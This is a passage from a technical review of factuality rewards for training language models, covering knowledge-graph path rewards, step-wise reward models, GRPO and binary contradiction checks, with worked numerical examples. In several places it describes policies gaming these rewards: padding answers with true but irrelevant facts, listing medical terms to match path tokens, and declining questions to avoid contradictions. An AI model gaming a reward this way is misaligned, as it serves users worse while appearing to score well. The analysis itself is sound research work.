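*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, by Yuval Kansal and Niraj Jha, uses a simpler comparison. Kansal and Jha take a path through a medical graph and have a language model write a multiple-choice question whose answer requires the facts on that path. Every question therefore comes with a correct option and a chain of triples that leads to it. For the lighthouse question, the chain would be (Ilse Marrow, designed, Averil Lighthouse) followed by (Averil Lighthouse, year of completion, 1968).

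The reward checks how many words, or tokens, from the names of the entities on the path appear in the policy's reasoning:

coverage = path tokens found in the reasoning / all path tokens

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + bonus, 1.5)

The bonus is 0.3 if at least two path tokens appear and 0 otherwise. A repetition penalty can then reduce the path reward. The final answer adds 0.1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a path with four tokens, and before the repetition penalty, the totals are:

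| Path tokens in the reasoning | Path reward | Total with the right answer | Total with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Two | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Three | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Four | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A wrong answer whose reasoning includes three quarters of the path tokens earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, while a right answer whose reasoning includes none of them earns 0.1. A wrong answer whose reasoning includes all of them earns 0.5, which is also more than a right answer earns when its reasoning includes one.

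Such reversals require a large difference in coverage, because a right answer scores 1.1 higher than a wrong one when coverage is equal. If both responses include at least two tokens, the wrong one scores higher only if its coverage exceeds the other's by more than 0.92. But even a narrow reversal matters in training. Kansal and Jha had the policy write two responses to each question, and the algorithm reinforced the one with the higher reward. In its usual form, this algorithm divides the difference between the rewards by their spread, so with only two responses, a difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 1.5.

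### What the count cannot see

The path reward counts only entity names and ignores negation and the relations between entities. "Ilse Marrow did not design the Averil Lighthouse, which dates from 1968" therefore gets full coverage of the lighthouse path, as does "Workers demolished Ilse Marrow's Averil Lighthouse in 1968." In medicine, a response could claim that a drug causes a disease and lose none of the path reward, even if the graph lists the drug as a possible treatment for that disease.

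The reward can also penalise sound reasoning that doesn't follow the graph path behind the question. One of Kansal and Jha's test questions is about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who needs help with nutrition during chemotherapy. The path for this question passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide. Their trained model's response included neither, but it reached the correct option, about contraception, by reasoning that some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. During training, this response would have received a lower reward than one that also mentioned the brain tumours and the drug.

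The safeguards deal with only some of these problems. The penalty for a wrong answer discourages reasoning that leads to the wrong option, but false reasoning can still lead to the right one of the four options. The repetition penalty prevents the policy from earning points by repeating itself, but the policy can still list many different medical terms, some of which may be on the path, because extra terms aren't penalized. The cap of 1.5 has no effect before the repetition penalty, because full coverage plus the bonus comes to exactly 1.5.

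The bonus is also easier to earn than the paper suggests. Kansal and Jha write that the reasoning must match at least two distinct entities, but their formula counts tokens. If a token is a single word, the two words of one entity, such as "Ewing's sarcoma", are enough to earn the bonus. A response may also earn it by restating the question, which often contains an entity from the path.

### From short paths to longer ones

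Kansal and Jha had 24,660 training questions with paths of one to three hops. They used 19,660 for supervised training on worked examples and the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions with paths of two to five hops.

Kansal and Jha's model, based on Qwen3-14B, answered 83.6% of the test questions correctly. A model trained on all 24,660 questions with supervised learning alone answered 76.0%. The reported gain was 7.5% on four-hop questions and 11.1% on five-hop questions, presumably in percentage points. Neither model had trained on paths of those lengths. Accuracy was highest on five-hop questions, at 89.3%. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts.

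That conclusion needs a comparison with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the answer alone. They did not report one for the 14-billion-parameter model, but they did for the version with 8 billion:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.9% |
| Then reward for the answer, 1 or 0 | 79.5% |
| Then reward for the answer, 0.1 or −1 | 79.5% |
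| Then path reward only | 79.3% |
| Then path reward, and 1 or 0 for the answer | 68.0% |
| Then path reward, and 0.1 or −1 for the answer | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came without the path reward, which added 2.7 points to the best result from the answer reward alone. On its own, the path reward did about as well as the answer reward, even though it never checks the chosen option.

The last two rows suggest that even the 2.7 points may not be reliable. The training algorithm compares responses to the same question, so only the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer should matter. This difference is 1.0 in one version and 1.1 in the other, and such a small change seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 14 points. The results may vary a lot between training runs, and the paper reports only one figure for each version.

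Two other results are reasons for caution. When Kansal and Jha skipped supervised training, adding the path reward gave lower accuracy than rewarding only the answer at all three training sizes they tried. Supervised training changed only a small set of added weights, while reinforcement learning changed the whole model. When they restricted reinforcement learning to the added weights, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.8%, less than after supervised training alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from changing more of the model.

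The test questions also resemble the training questions. Both come from the same medical graph and question-writing process, and most test questions share at least one triple with a training question. Memorised chains probably don't explain the results, since only 1.0% of the test questions contain three consecutive triples from a training question, and accuracy on these was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% on questions with no shared triples. But the model may have learned patterns in how the process produces questions and wrong options. Larger general models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored lower on the longer paths, had no such training. A test with questions written by doctors, or drawn from another graph, would show more clearly whether the model had learned to combine medical facts.

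### Training language models to judge paths

Counting names requires a known path for each question. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to judge whether a path through a graph leads to the right diagnosis for a patient. They extracted medical concepts from intensive care notes and followed links up to two hops from each concept. A path counted as valid if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses. This gave 27,535 training examples from 326 notes.

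The label depends only on where the path ends. A path could reach the right diagnosis through a link irrelevant to the patient and still count as valid. A model could therefore do well by recognising a plausible diagnosis at the end, without judging the steps before it.

Khatwani and colleagues tried five versions of the task, in which the model had to pick the one valid path from ten, pick it from two, find all the valid paths among ten, predict the next step of a path, or complete the path. They tried supervised training, averaging the weights of two trained models, learning from pairs of good and bad choices, reinforcement learning with a point for each correct choice, and training on explanations written by a larger model.

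The best combinations raised the scores for picking one path from ten a great deal. Khatwani and colleagues then gave the trained judges patients' notes and asked them to write the diagnoses themselves:

| Model | Judging paths: before / after | Writing diagnoses: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 / 85.0 | 21.1 / 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 / 76.9 | 5.7 / 15.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 26.1 / 84.4 | 22.5 / 22.2 |

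These are ROUGE-L scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how much wording two texts share in the same order. A correct choice in an unexpected format can lose points, and a wrong path can gain points by sharing words with the right one, so a score of 85.0 doesn't mean the model picked the right path 85% of the time.

The best path judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, became worse at writing diagnoses. Qwen3-8B improved, but from a very low starting point, and it did better still (22.2) when Khatwani and colleagues trained it directly on diagnoses. On 251 multiple-choice diagnosis questions, the best path judge based on Qwen3-8B got 57.0% right, up from 44.2% before training. Gemma-7B rose from 31.1% to 43.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B only from 63.7% to 64.9%. These figures somewhat overstate the typical result because they show only the best of several trained versions of each model.

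The skill didn't transfer reliably even between forms of the same task. After supervised training on choosing among ten paths, Qwen2.5-7B's score on choosing between two fell from 78.5 to 33.3. Khatwani and colleagues conclude that this training mainly taught the model the format of the task. Their scoring may also miss some correct answers. In one example, the model predicted "Hyperkalemia" as the next step and got no credit because the graph's label for the condition is "K excess".

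Kansal and Jha attribute the weak transfer to the lack of training that teaches single facts first and then how to combine them, though they did not test this explanation. In their experiments, supervised training before reinforcement learning helped, but Khatwani and colleagues' best judges had supervised training too. The two studies also differ in their data, questions, model sizes and measures, any of which could matter.

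Kansal and Jha use a fixed formula to train a model that answers questions, whereas Khatwani and colleagues train a judge and then test whether it can make diagnoses. A good judge need not be good at diagnosis. Khatwani and colleagues do not use the judge's scores to train another model or choose among that model's responses, so the weak transfer doesn't show that the judge would make a poor reward model.

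### Later steps that hide an earlier mistake

Judging a path only by its end overlooks mistakes along the way. Judging every step avoids this, but averaging the scores has the same drawback as Lung-R1's sum, since correct steps can offset a serious mistake. The path coverage reward has a similar weakness, because a missing name lowers the score by the same amount whether it is a minor detail or the link on which the answer depends.

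Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, try to prevent this in a reward model that scores paths through a graph one step at a time. The model reads the question and the path so far, and estimates the risk pₜ that step t is wrong or irrelevant. The score for the path up to step k is

log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂) + … + log(1 − pₖ)

which ranks paths in the same order as the product of the safety estimates, 1 − pₜ. Two invented paths show the difference from an average:

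| Path | Risk at each step | Average safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serious mistake | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Four doubtful steps | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The two paths have the same average, but the second has a clearly higher product. Adding six more steps with a risk of 0.1 each to the first path raises its average to 0.82 but lowers its product to 0.04, so later steps can't offset the mistake when the product is used.

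The product also has a drawback, because every extra step lowers it, even a good step. At a risk of 0.1 per step, a two-step path scores 0.81 and a five-step path scores 0.59. A search that used only this score would tend to stop too early.

Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore add log wₖ, where wₖ is an estimate of how well the entity types on the path match those the question requires. One of their questions requires a path from a disease to a gene to a microRNA, a small molecule that helps control genes. Suppose each step has a risk of 0.1. A path that stops at the gene has a product of 0.90, higher than the complete path's 0.81. If wₖ is 0.5 for the unfinished path and 0.9 for the complete one, the scores become 0.45 and 0.73, so the complete path ranks higher.

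They trained the model on pairs of good and bad paths, and taught it to separate each pair both at the end and at the first wrong step. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, it ranked new pairs correctly more often than the best of three other step-by-step reward models:

| Questions | Best other model | SCPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases and microRNAs | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Chinese criminal law | 87.0% | 88.1% |
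| General knowledge | 80.2% | 81.9% |

The standard deviations across five splits of the data were 1.5 to 1.6 points for SCPRM and 1.6 to 1.9 for the best other models. SCPRM's leads on law and general knowledge are about that size or smaller, so only the medical result is reasonably clear. For the general questions, Chen, Liu and colleagues made the bad paths by replacing an entity or relation at random, which may produce mistakes that are easier to spot than a language model's.

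SCPRM's scores were used to guide a search through the graph, not to train a policy. The search found a correct answer among its top three for 85.0% of the medical questions, compared with 83.1% for the best competing method, which used GPT-4o-mini to choose paths. SCPRM led by 1.1 points on law and 0.5 on general knowledge. All three leads were within or close to one standard deviation of SCPRM's results.

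The paths in the search already consist of triples from the graph, but to score a written response with such a model, a program would first have to turn its sentences into a path. An error in that conversion could look like a mistake in the reasoning. Because later steps cannot bring the product back up after a high-risk step, one such error could give a correct response a bad score.

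## Training a language model on a knowledge-checked reward

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the training algorithm uses it. Most recent systems that train a policy on a factual score use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the scores of several responses to the same question. One wrong score therefore changes how the algorithm treats every response in the group.

### Comparing responses to the same question

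For each training question, the policy writes a group of n responses and the reward model scores them. GRPO then gives each response an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Training makes a response's tokens more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a true sentence becomes less likely when the judge rejects the response because of a different sentence. GRPO limits how fast the policy changes both with the KL penalty and by no longer pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction in one update.

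Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected score. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain that this network is typically as large as the policy. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's average score instead.

If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This is common when the reward is all or nothing and the question is hard. If each response has a 5% chance of passing, 81% of groups of four contain no passing response.

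### One false alarm in a group of four

Suppose a user asks about the Averil Lighthouse. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction with the record and 0 otherwise. The first response below is true, but the judge wrongly treats a lamp first lit in 1969 as contradicting a completion date of 1968.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a correct judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and detailed: "Ilse Marrow designed it. Workers completed it in 1968. The lamp was first lit in 1969." | 0 | −1 | +0.58 |
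| True and plain: "Ilse Marrow designed it." | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| Vague: "It is a lighthouse on the coast." | 1 | +1 | +0.58 |
| False: "Tomas Reed designed it." | 0 | −1 | −1.73 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so training discourages the true, detailed answer as strongly as the false one. The false alarm also causes training to discourage the false answer less and reinforce the vague one more. Even a correct judge would give the vague and detailed answers the same reward, because the reward depends only on whether the judge finds a contradiction.

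An error that affects the whole group equally does no such harm. If the reward is the share of supported claims and a gap in the record lowers all four scores by 0.2, the mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. If the judge wrongly rejects all four responses under the all-or-nothing rule, the advantages are zero, so the question produces no training signal, useful or misleading.

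Random errors push the policy in different directions and partly average out, but the false alarm about the lamp doesn't cancel, because it affects only responses that mention 1969. It is likely to recur whenever a response mentions that year, since the judge will compare the response with the same record. Each time, the policy becomes less likely to mention the lamp.

Random false alarms still favour short responses under an all-or-nothing rule. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, a response with 5 true claims passes 90% of the time and one with 20 passes 67% of the time.

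### A reward for avoiding contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with this kind of reward. They took questions from real conversations with chatbots and stored up to ten web pages for each. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant chunks of text for each response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the response for contradictions with them. The team also trained models on VeriScore, which checks claims one by one, and on a language model's rating of general quality.

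The next table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short answers were to factual questions from PopQA and difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. The last column averages scores on ten tests of abilities such as following instructions, mathematics and coding.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General ability |
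|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| General quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

Training on general quality alone made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting the factual error in a response raised its quality rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The binary reward did best on both factual measures, and its lead on short answers came largely from the model declining to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1. The published figures imply that out of 100 PopQA questions, the original model answered about 20 correctly, got 71 wrong and declined 8. After training, it answered 18 correctly, got 27 wrong and declined 55. It mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3%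 to 40.2%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the trained model to guess rather than decline, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

A policy could earn the full reward by declining every question. The KL penalty is what discourages this, and the mathematics shows why it can work. The policy that best balances the reward r against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

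π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 0 or 1, every passing response gets the same factor, e^(1/β), so passing responses keep their relative probabilities. If the starting model was twice as likely to give a certain true answer as to decline, the ideal trained policy is too. A score based on the share of supported claims doesn't have this property. With β at 0.001, a response scoring 1.00 gains a factor of e^50 over one scoring 0.95, even if the difference comes from the judge's preference for a certain wording.

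Training stops long before reaching this ideal policy, but the formula fits the explanation by Chen, Asai and colleagues that the model changes least when it keeps confident answers and declines uncertain ones. The formula also shows how false alarms do lasting damage, since a true answer that the judge always rejects disappears along with the false ones.

### Saying less

Long answers seldom pass an all-or-nothing check, so the responses that keep their probability are mostly short. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 because the model made far fewer false claims. The average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

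The result was worse in a test with a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.001). The policy wrote short, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error, and it scored lower on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers by general quality. Raising β to 0.003 solved the problem. This test was presumably on the smaller model, because Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter policy, which didn't lose quality in this way. Developers probably have to find the right value for each model.

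Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three variants of the reward, and all three lowered the quality of the answers. A VeriScore reward that passed any score of at least 0.5 was still sensitive to style. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict led the policy to add true but less relevant statements. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge encouraged styles that the judge happened to rate highly. The researchers conclude that the reward has to be binary and assess the response as a whole.

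The comparison with VeriScore is less clear. On AlpacaEval, the VeriScore reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. With Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore reward caused a much smaller drop, from 41.7 to 38.4. Chen, Asai and colleagues also report that they stopped training when a policy fell by more than 10% on any of the general tests. They use the same tests to show that the binary reward preserves general ability, so the stopping rule limits how large a loss they could find.

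### Adding true but irrelevant facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to keep a claim-by-claim score while preventing the policy from exploiting it. In an early experiment, they asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Checking each claim separately gives this answer a high score, although it says almost nothing about Wildes.

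Their reward therefore has three parts. For a response with T claims, of which the search results support F, it is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first part measures accuracy and the second measures detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the response over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. Responses in the wrong format get −1.

Even the first part gives some credit for detail, because of the extra 1 in the denominator. A response whose only claim is true gets 0.50, while a response with 20 claims, all true, gets 0.95. Beyond 20, more true claims add little to the score.

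They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model, on about 4,000 questions with four responses to each. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They then tested different weights on six sets of questions that need long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer to the original model's.

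| Reward | λ | μ | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

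The policy that scored best on factual measures wrote the least useful answers. Rewarding detail raised accuracy and the number of supported claims, but much of the gain came from general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the preference part to the reward made the answers more useful but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. With the larger weight on detail, the policy began to exploit the reward again.

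The paper's main model was trained with λ set to 0, so the detail part didn't contribute to the headline result. The trained model's answers still contained more supported facts than the original model's, contrary to the usual worry that rewarding accuracy makes answers shorter. The extra 1 in the formula may have helped.

The preference part has too little weight to prevent every irrelevant answer. Suppose 6 of the 10 claims in a response about Wildes are supported, and the response wins the comparison. With λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, it gets 6/11 + 0.1 = 0.65. A response with 30 true claims about immigration law gets 30/31 = 0.97 even if it loses the comparison. The measure still worked on average, probably because most groups don't contain responses this different in accuracy.

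Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. With DPO, 67.8% of claims were supported, almost the same as for their main model, but the win rate was only 37.8%, compared with the main model's 54.4%. They credit the higher win rate partly to online training, in which the policy learns from its own latest responses. However, they chose the DPO pairs by accuracy, without the preference part of the main model's reward. Online training on accuracy alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so roughly two thirds of the gap comes from adding the preference part.

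No people checked the results. Training and testing used different language models, which makes it less likely that the policy learned only to score well with one judge. But both stages used versions of VeriScore, so a weakness in that method could affect both.

### Rewarding facts in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a correct answer can follow from false statements. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, therefore reward supported facts in the reasoning. Their questions have known answers, and the reward is

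format + 2, if the answer is correct

format − 1 + min(supported facts / 15, 1), if it is wrong

where the format part is 1 if the response has the required layout and −1 otherwise. A correct answer in the right format gets 3, however many false statements led to it. A wrong answer gets between 0 and 1. The facts in the reasoning therefore matter only when the answer is wrong, where the reward gives partial credit.

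The formula also counts supported facts without subtracting unsupported ones. Reasoning with 15 supported facts and 30 false claims gets the same credit as reasoning with only the 15 supported facts. A policy could learn to recite safe facts from Wikipedia, since relevance doesn't affect the credit.

Ren and colleagues give declining to answer the same −1 reward as a wrong answer. This removes the incentive to decline but gives the policy a reason to guess, which conflicts with their aim of teaching it where its knowledge ends. Their accuracy figure for SimpleQA excludes questions the policy declined, so it doesn't show whether the policy declined too rarely.

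They trained two models with 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the models went through supervised training on worked examples. For the model based on DeepSeek-R1, Ren and colleagues then tested different parts of the reward:

| Reward after supervised training | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 36.8 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |
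| Format and facts | 37.8 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 |
| Format and answer | 37.8 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 37.4 | 13.3 |

The first three columns show scores for factual accuracy, and the last two show scores for science and competition mathematics. Adding the fact check to the other two parts of the reward raised the factual scores by at most 0.5 points. The original model scored 33.1, 1.9 and 11.2 on the factual tests, so the model trained with a reward that checked only the format had already made most of the improvement. That improvement must have come mainly from the supervised training.

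When the model had no supervised training first, adding the fact reward lowered its mathematics score from 20.0% to 6.7%. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting goals and reward hacking. But the test has only 30 problems, so the model went from six correct answers to two, which could be largely chance. After supervised training, adding the fact reward lowered the score by one problem. The fact reward may well have conflicted with the answer reward, but this test is weak evidence that it did.

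### Judging each step

In *KnowRL*, all the tokens in a response still get the same advantage. Li and Ng (2025) instead adjust the advantage for individual sentences of the reasoning in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. A judge scores each sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, as with remarks such as "Wait" that state no fact. The reward for the response is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. With three supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, the average is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4, so the reward is 1.4 with a correct answer and 0.4 with a wrong one.

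GRPO then computes the advantages as usual, but Li and Ng reverse the sign for some sentences. A supported sentence in a response with a negative advantage gets a positive one, and a contradicted sentence in a response with a positive advantage gets a negative one. Neutral sentences keep the advantage of the whole response.

This rule would limit the damage of the false alarm in the detailed answer about the lighthouse. The response's advantage is −1, but the judge marks the sentences about Ilse Marrow and 1968 as supported, so their tokens would get +1. Only the sentence about the lamp would keep −1. The policy would still learn to leave out that fact, but it would no longer learn to leave out the other two.

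The rule could also encourage padding, because a supported sentence never gets a negative advantage, even if it is irrelevant. Li and Ng report better mathematical reasoning and fewer hallucinations with Qwen2.5 and Llama models, so any padding evidently didn't cancel out the benefits on their tests.

They also argue that their method can improve a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. A reward for the final answer alone is then always 0, so the policy gets no signal about how to improve. Scoring the sentences helps if the responses reason differently, because some then score higher than others. But if all the responses are identical, they get the same scores, so their advantages are zero and stay zero when the sign is reversed.

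### The time needed for checking

Training must pause until the judge has scored the latest responses. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per response because it handled most claims one after another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues process the sentences, searches and claims in parallel, which cuts the time to less than five seconds. For 4,000 questions with four responses each, checking the responses one by one would take about 22 days at two minutes each and 22 hours at five seconds each. The faster version required 32 high-end graphics processors for the judge alone, compared with 40 for training the policy and generating its responses.

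The binary reward saves time because the judge reads the whole response and the retrieved text once instead of checking each claim separately. Chen, Asai and colleagues could check two to four times as many responses this way as with VeriScore in the same time. *KnowRL* uses a small entailment model to compare facts with Wikipedia, but it still calls GPT-4o-mini to split the reasoning into facts and to grade the answer. Ren and colleagues list these calls and the retrieval among the method's limitations.

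Chen, Asai and colleagues also save time by storing web pages before training, so no response requires a new search. They found the pages by searching for the text of an existing answer to each question, so the pages may not mention a different true fact that the policy states. Only a reward for supported claims penalises claims that the pages don't mention, so the VeriScore reward may have been at a disadvantage if it used the same pages. A misleading passage also stays in the collection throughout training, which makes errors more likely to repeat.

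### A later comparison

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with the binary reward and with the combined reward for accuracy, detail and preference. They measured accuracy as the share of supported claims. Their measure of helpfulness is VeriScore's second term, which compares the number of supported claims with the typical number for that kind of question. The table gives averages over five collections of questions, in the order before training, after the combined reward, and after the binary reward:

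| Model | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

Neither reward raised accuracy by more than 2.5 points on any model, whereas both original papers reported gains of more than 20 points. The difference is clearest for biographies written by Qwen3-8B, which were tested in both studies of the binary reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the share of supported claims rose from 24% to 54%, but in the later comparison it went from 31% to 30%.

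The two Llama models improved on VeriScore's overall measure, but only because they made more supported claims. Their accuracy fell or hardly changed, so they must have made more unsupported claims as well. In the original study, the binary reward instead cut the number of claims in biographies by more than half. Its effect on length evidently depends on the model and the training set-up.

The original results may still be correct. Luo and colleagues used different training questions, taken from Reddit, and GPT-5 as the judge in their tests. They were also proposing their own method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for the two rewards. A weak KL penalty can ruin the binary reward, and a strong one can presumably keep it from having much effect. Still, the method gained 30 points in one study and nothing in another, so it isn't yet reliable.

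Their own method uses similar fact-checks but no reward. VeriScore labels each sentence of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 removes or softens the parts of the answer that depend on unreliable sentences. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the revised answer. This raised accuracy by 7.5 to 10.6 points. Here, too, much of the improvement came with shorter answers, by 56% to 63% for the Qwen models.

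### Why a wrong graph can be harmless in a different kind of reward

Some rewards based on a knowledge graph can guide learning without changing which behaviour is best, even if the graph is wrong. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) studied this with simple agents in a grid of rooms. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and is rewarded only at the end. A small knowledge graph contains facts such as (key, opens, door).

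Syed's agents get hints through potential-based shaping. A function Φ, the potential, gives each situation s a number that estimates progress, for example a higher number once the agent holds the key. When the agent moves from situation s to s′, it gets an extra reward of

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the potential goes from 0 to 1 to 3 and back to 0 at the end, the extra rewards are 1, 2 and −3, which add up to 0. The intermediate values cancel in the same way for every route, including with a smaller γ. Only the starting potential remains, with a minus sign, and it is the same for all routes from that start. The best route therefore stays the best, as a theorem from 1999 proves. A wrong graph can send the agent in unhelpful directions and slow its learning, but it can't make a worse route optimal.

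The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Syed measured learning by the area under the learning curve, where a higher value means the agent learned faster. The area was 0.39 without a graph and 0.65 with shaping from a correct graph. When Syed replaced the important facts with false ones, the results were about the same as without a graph.

Syed also tried masking, which uses the graph to forbid actions that seem pointless. With a correct graph, masking did slightly better than shaping, at 0.69. With the false facts, masking blocked 82% of the chances to pick up the key or open the door. A factual reward that gives 0 to every response the record contradicts resembles masking more than shaping, because training makes the rejected responses rare even when they are true.

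The theorem assumes that the potential depends on the full situation, but Syed's agents saw only part of the grid. Syed found no sign that this changed what they learned, though the experiments used small grid worlds, not language models.

A factuality score on a finished response has no such guarantee, because no later reward cancels the score. If one response gets 0.9 and another 0.6, the difference stays in the total and can change which response is best. The same is true of the average of Li and Ng's sentence marks and of the path reward for naming the right entities.

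A designer could turn a factuality score into a potential, such as the number of supported claims so far minus the number of contradicted ones. For the detailed lighthouse answer, this potential would go from 0 to 1 to 2, then back to 1 after the false alarm about the lamp. If the designer sets it to 0 at the end, the extra rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0. The vague answer also gets 0, so the false alarm no longer puts the detailed answer at a disadvantage.

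However, the false answer also gets 0. Shaping preserves the best behaviour under the reward it is added to, so that reward must already favour true answers. For questions with known answers, that reward could be a mark for the final answer. For open questions, the factuality score is usually the only part of the reward that measures truth, and turning it into a potential would remove it from the total.

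In its usual form, GRPO uses only the total reward for each response. The shaping rewards add the same amount to every total in the group, so they would cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and the policy would learn nothing from them. They could have an effect only with an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps.

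## When the fact is missing from the record

A factual reward needs a rule for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The example graph doesn't include the cost of the Averil Lighthouse, so a judge that relies on it cannot tell whether "$90,000" is right. The policy learns from whatever rule the reward applies to such claims, whether or not the rule makes sense.

### False or unknown

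Database researchers treat a fact missing from the record as either false (the closed-world assumption) or unknown (the open-world assumption). *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small record about Marie Curie that lists her as a citizen of Poland. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown".

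"No" is the right answer here, but the same record omits her Russian and French citizenships, so a closed-world judge would also reject the true claim that she was a French citizen. An open-world judge avoids this mistake, but it can never conclude that a claim is false just because the record doesn't contain it.

The closed-world reading suits sources that are complete by design, such as a company's list of its own employees. Large public knowledge graphs mostly use the open-world reading. A compromise, the partial completeness assumption, treats a field as complete if it has at least one value and as unknown if it is empty. This works well for a year of birth but fails for Curie's awards, because the example record lists her Nobel Prize in Physics and omits the one in Chemistry. Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption nevertheless often holds in real knowledge graphs.

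### How much is missing

In 2016, according to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), Wikidata named the father of only 2% of the people in it. For a recent figure, Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded 6.5 million entries about people on 6 August 2026. Almost two thirds had no place of birth. Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026), in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, found a very different picture for the 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag between 1949 and 2021:

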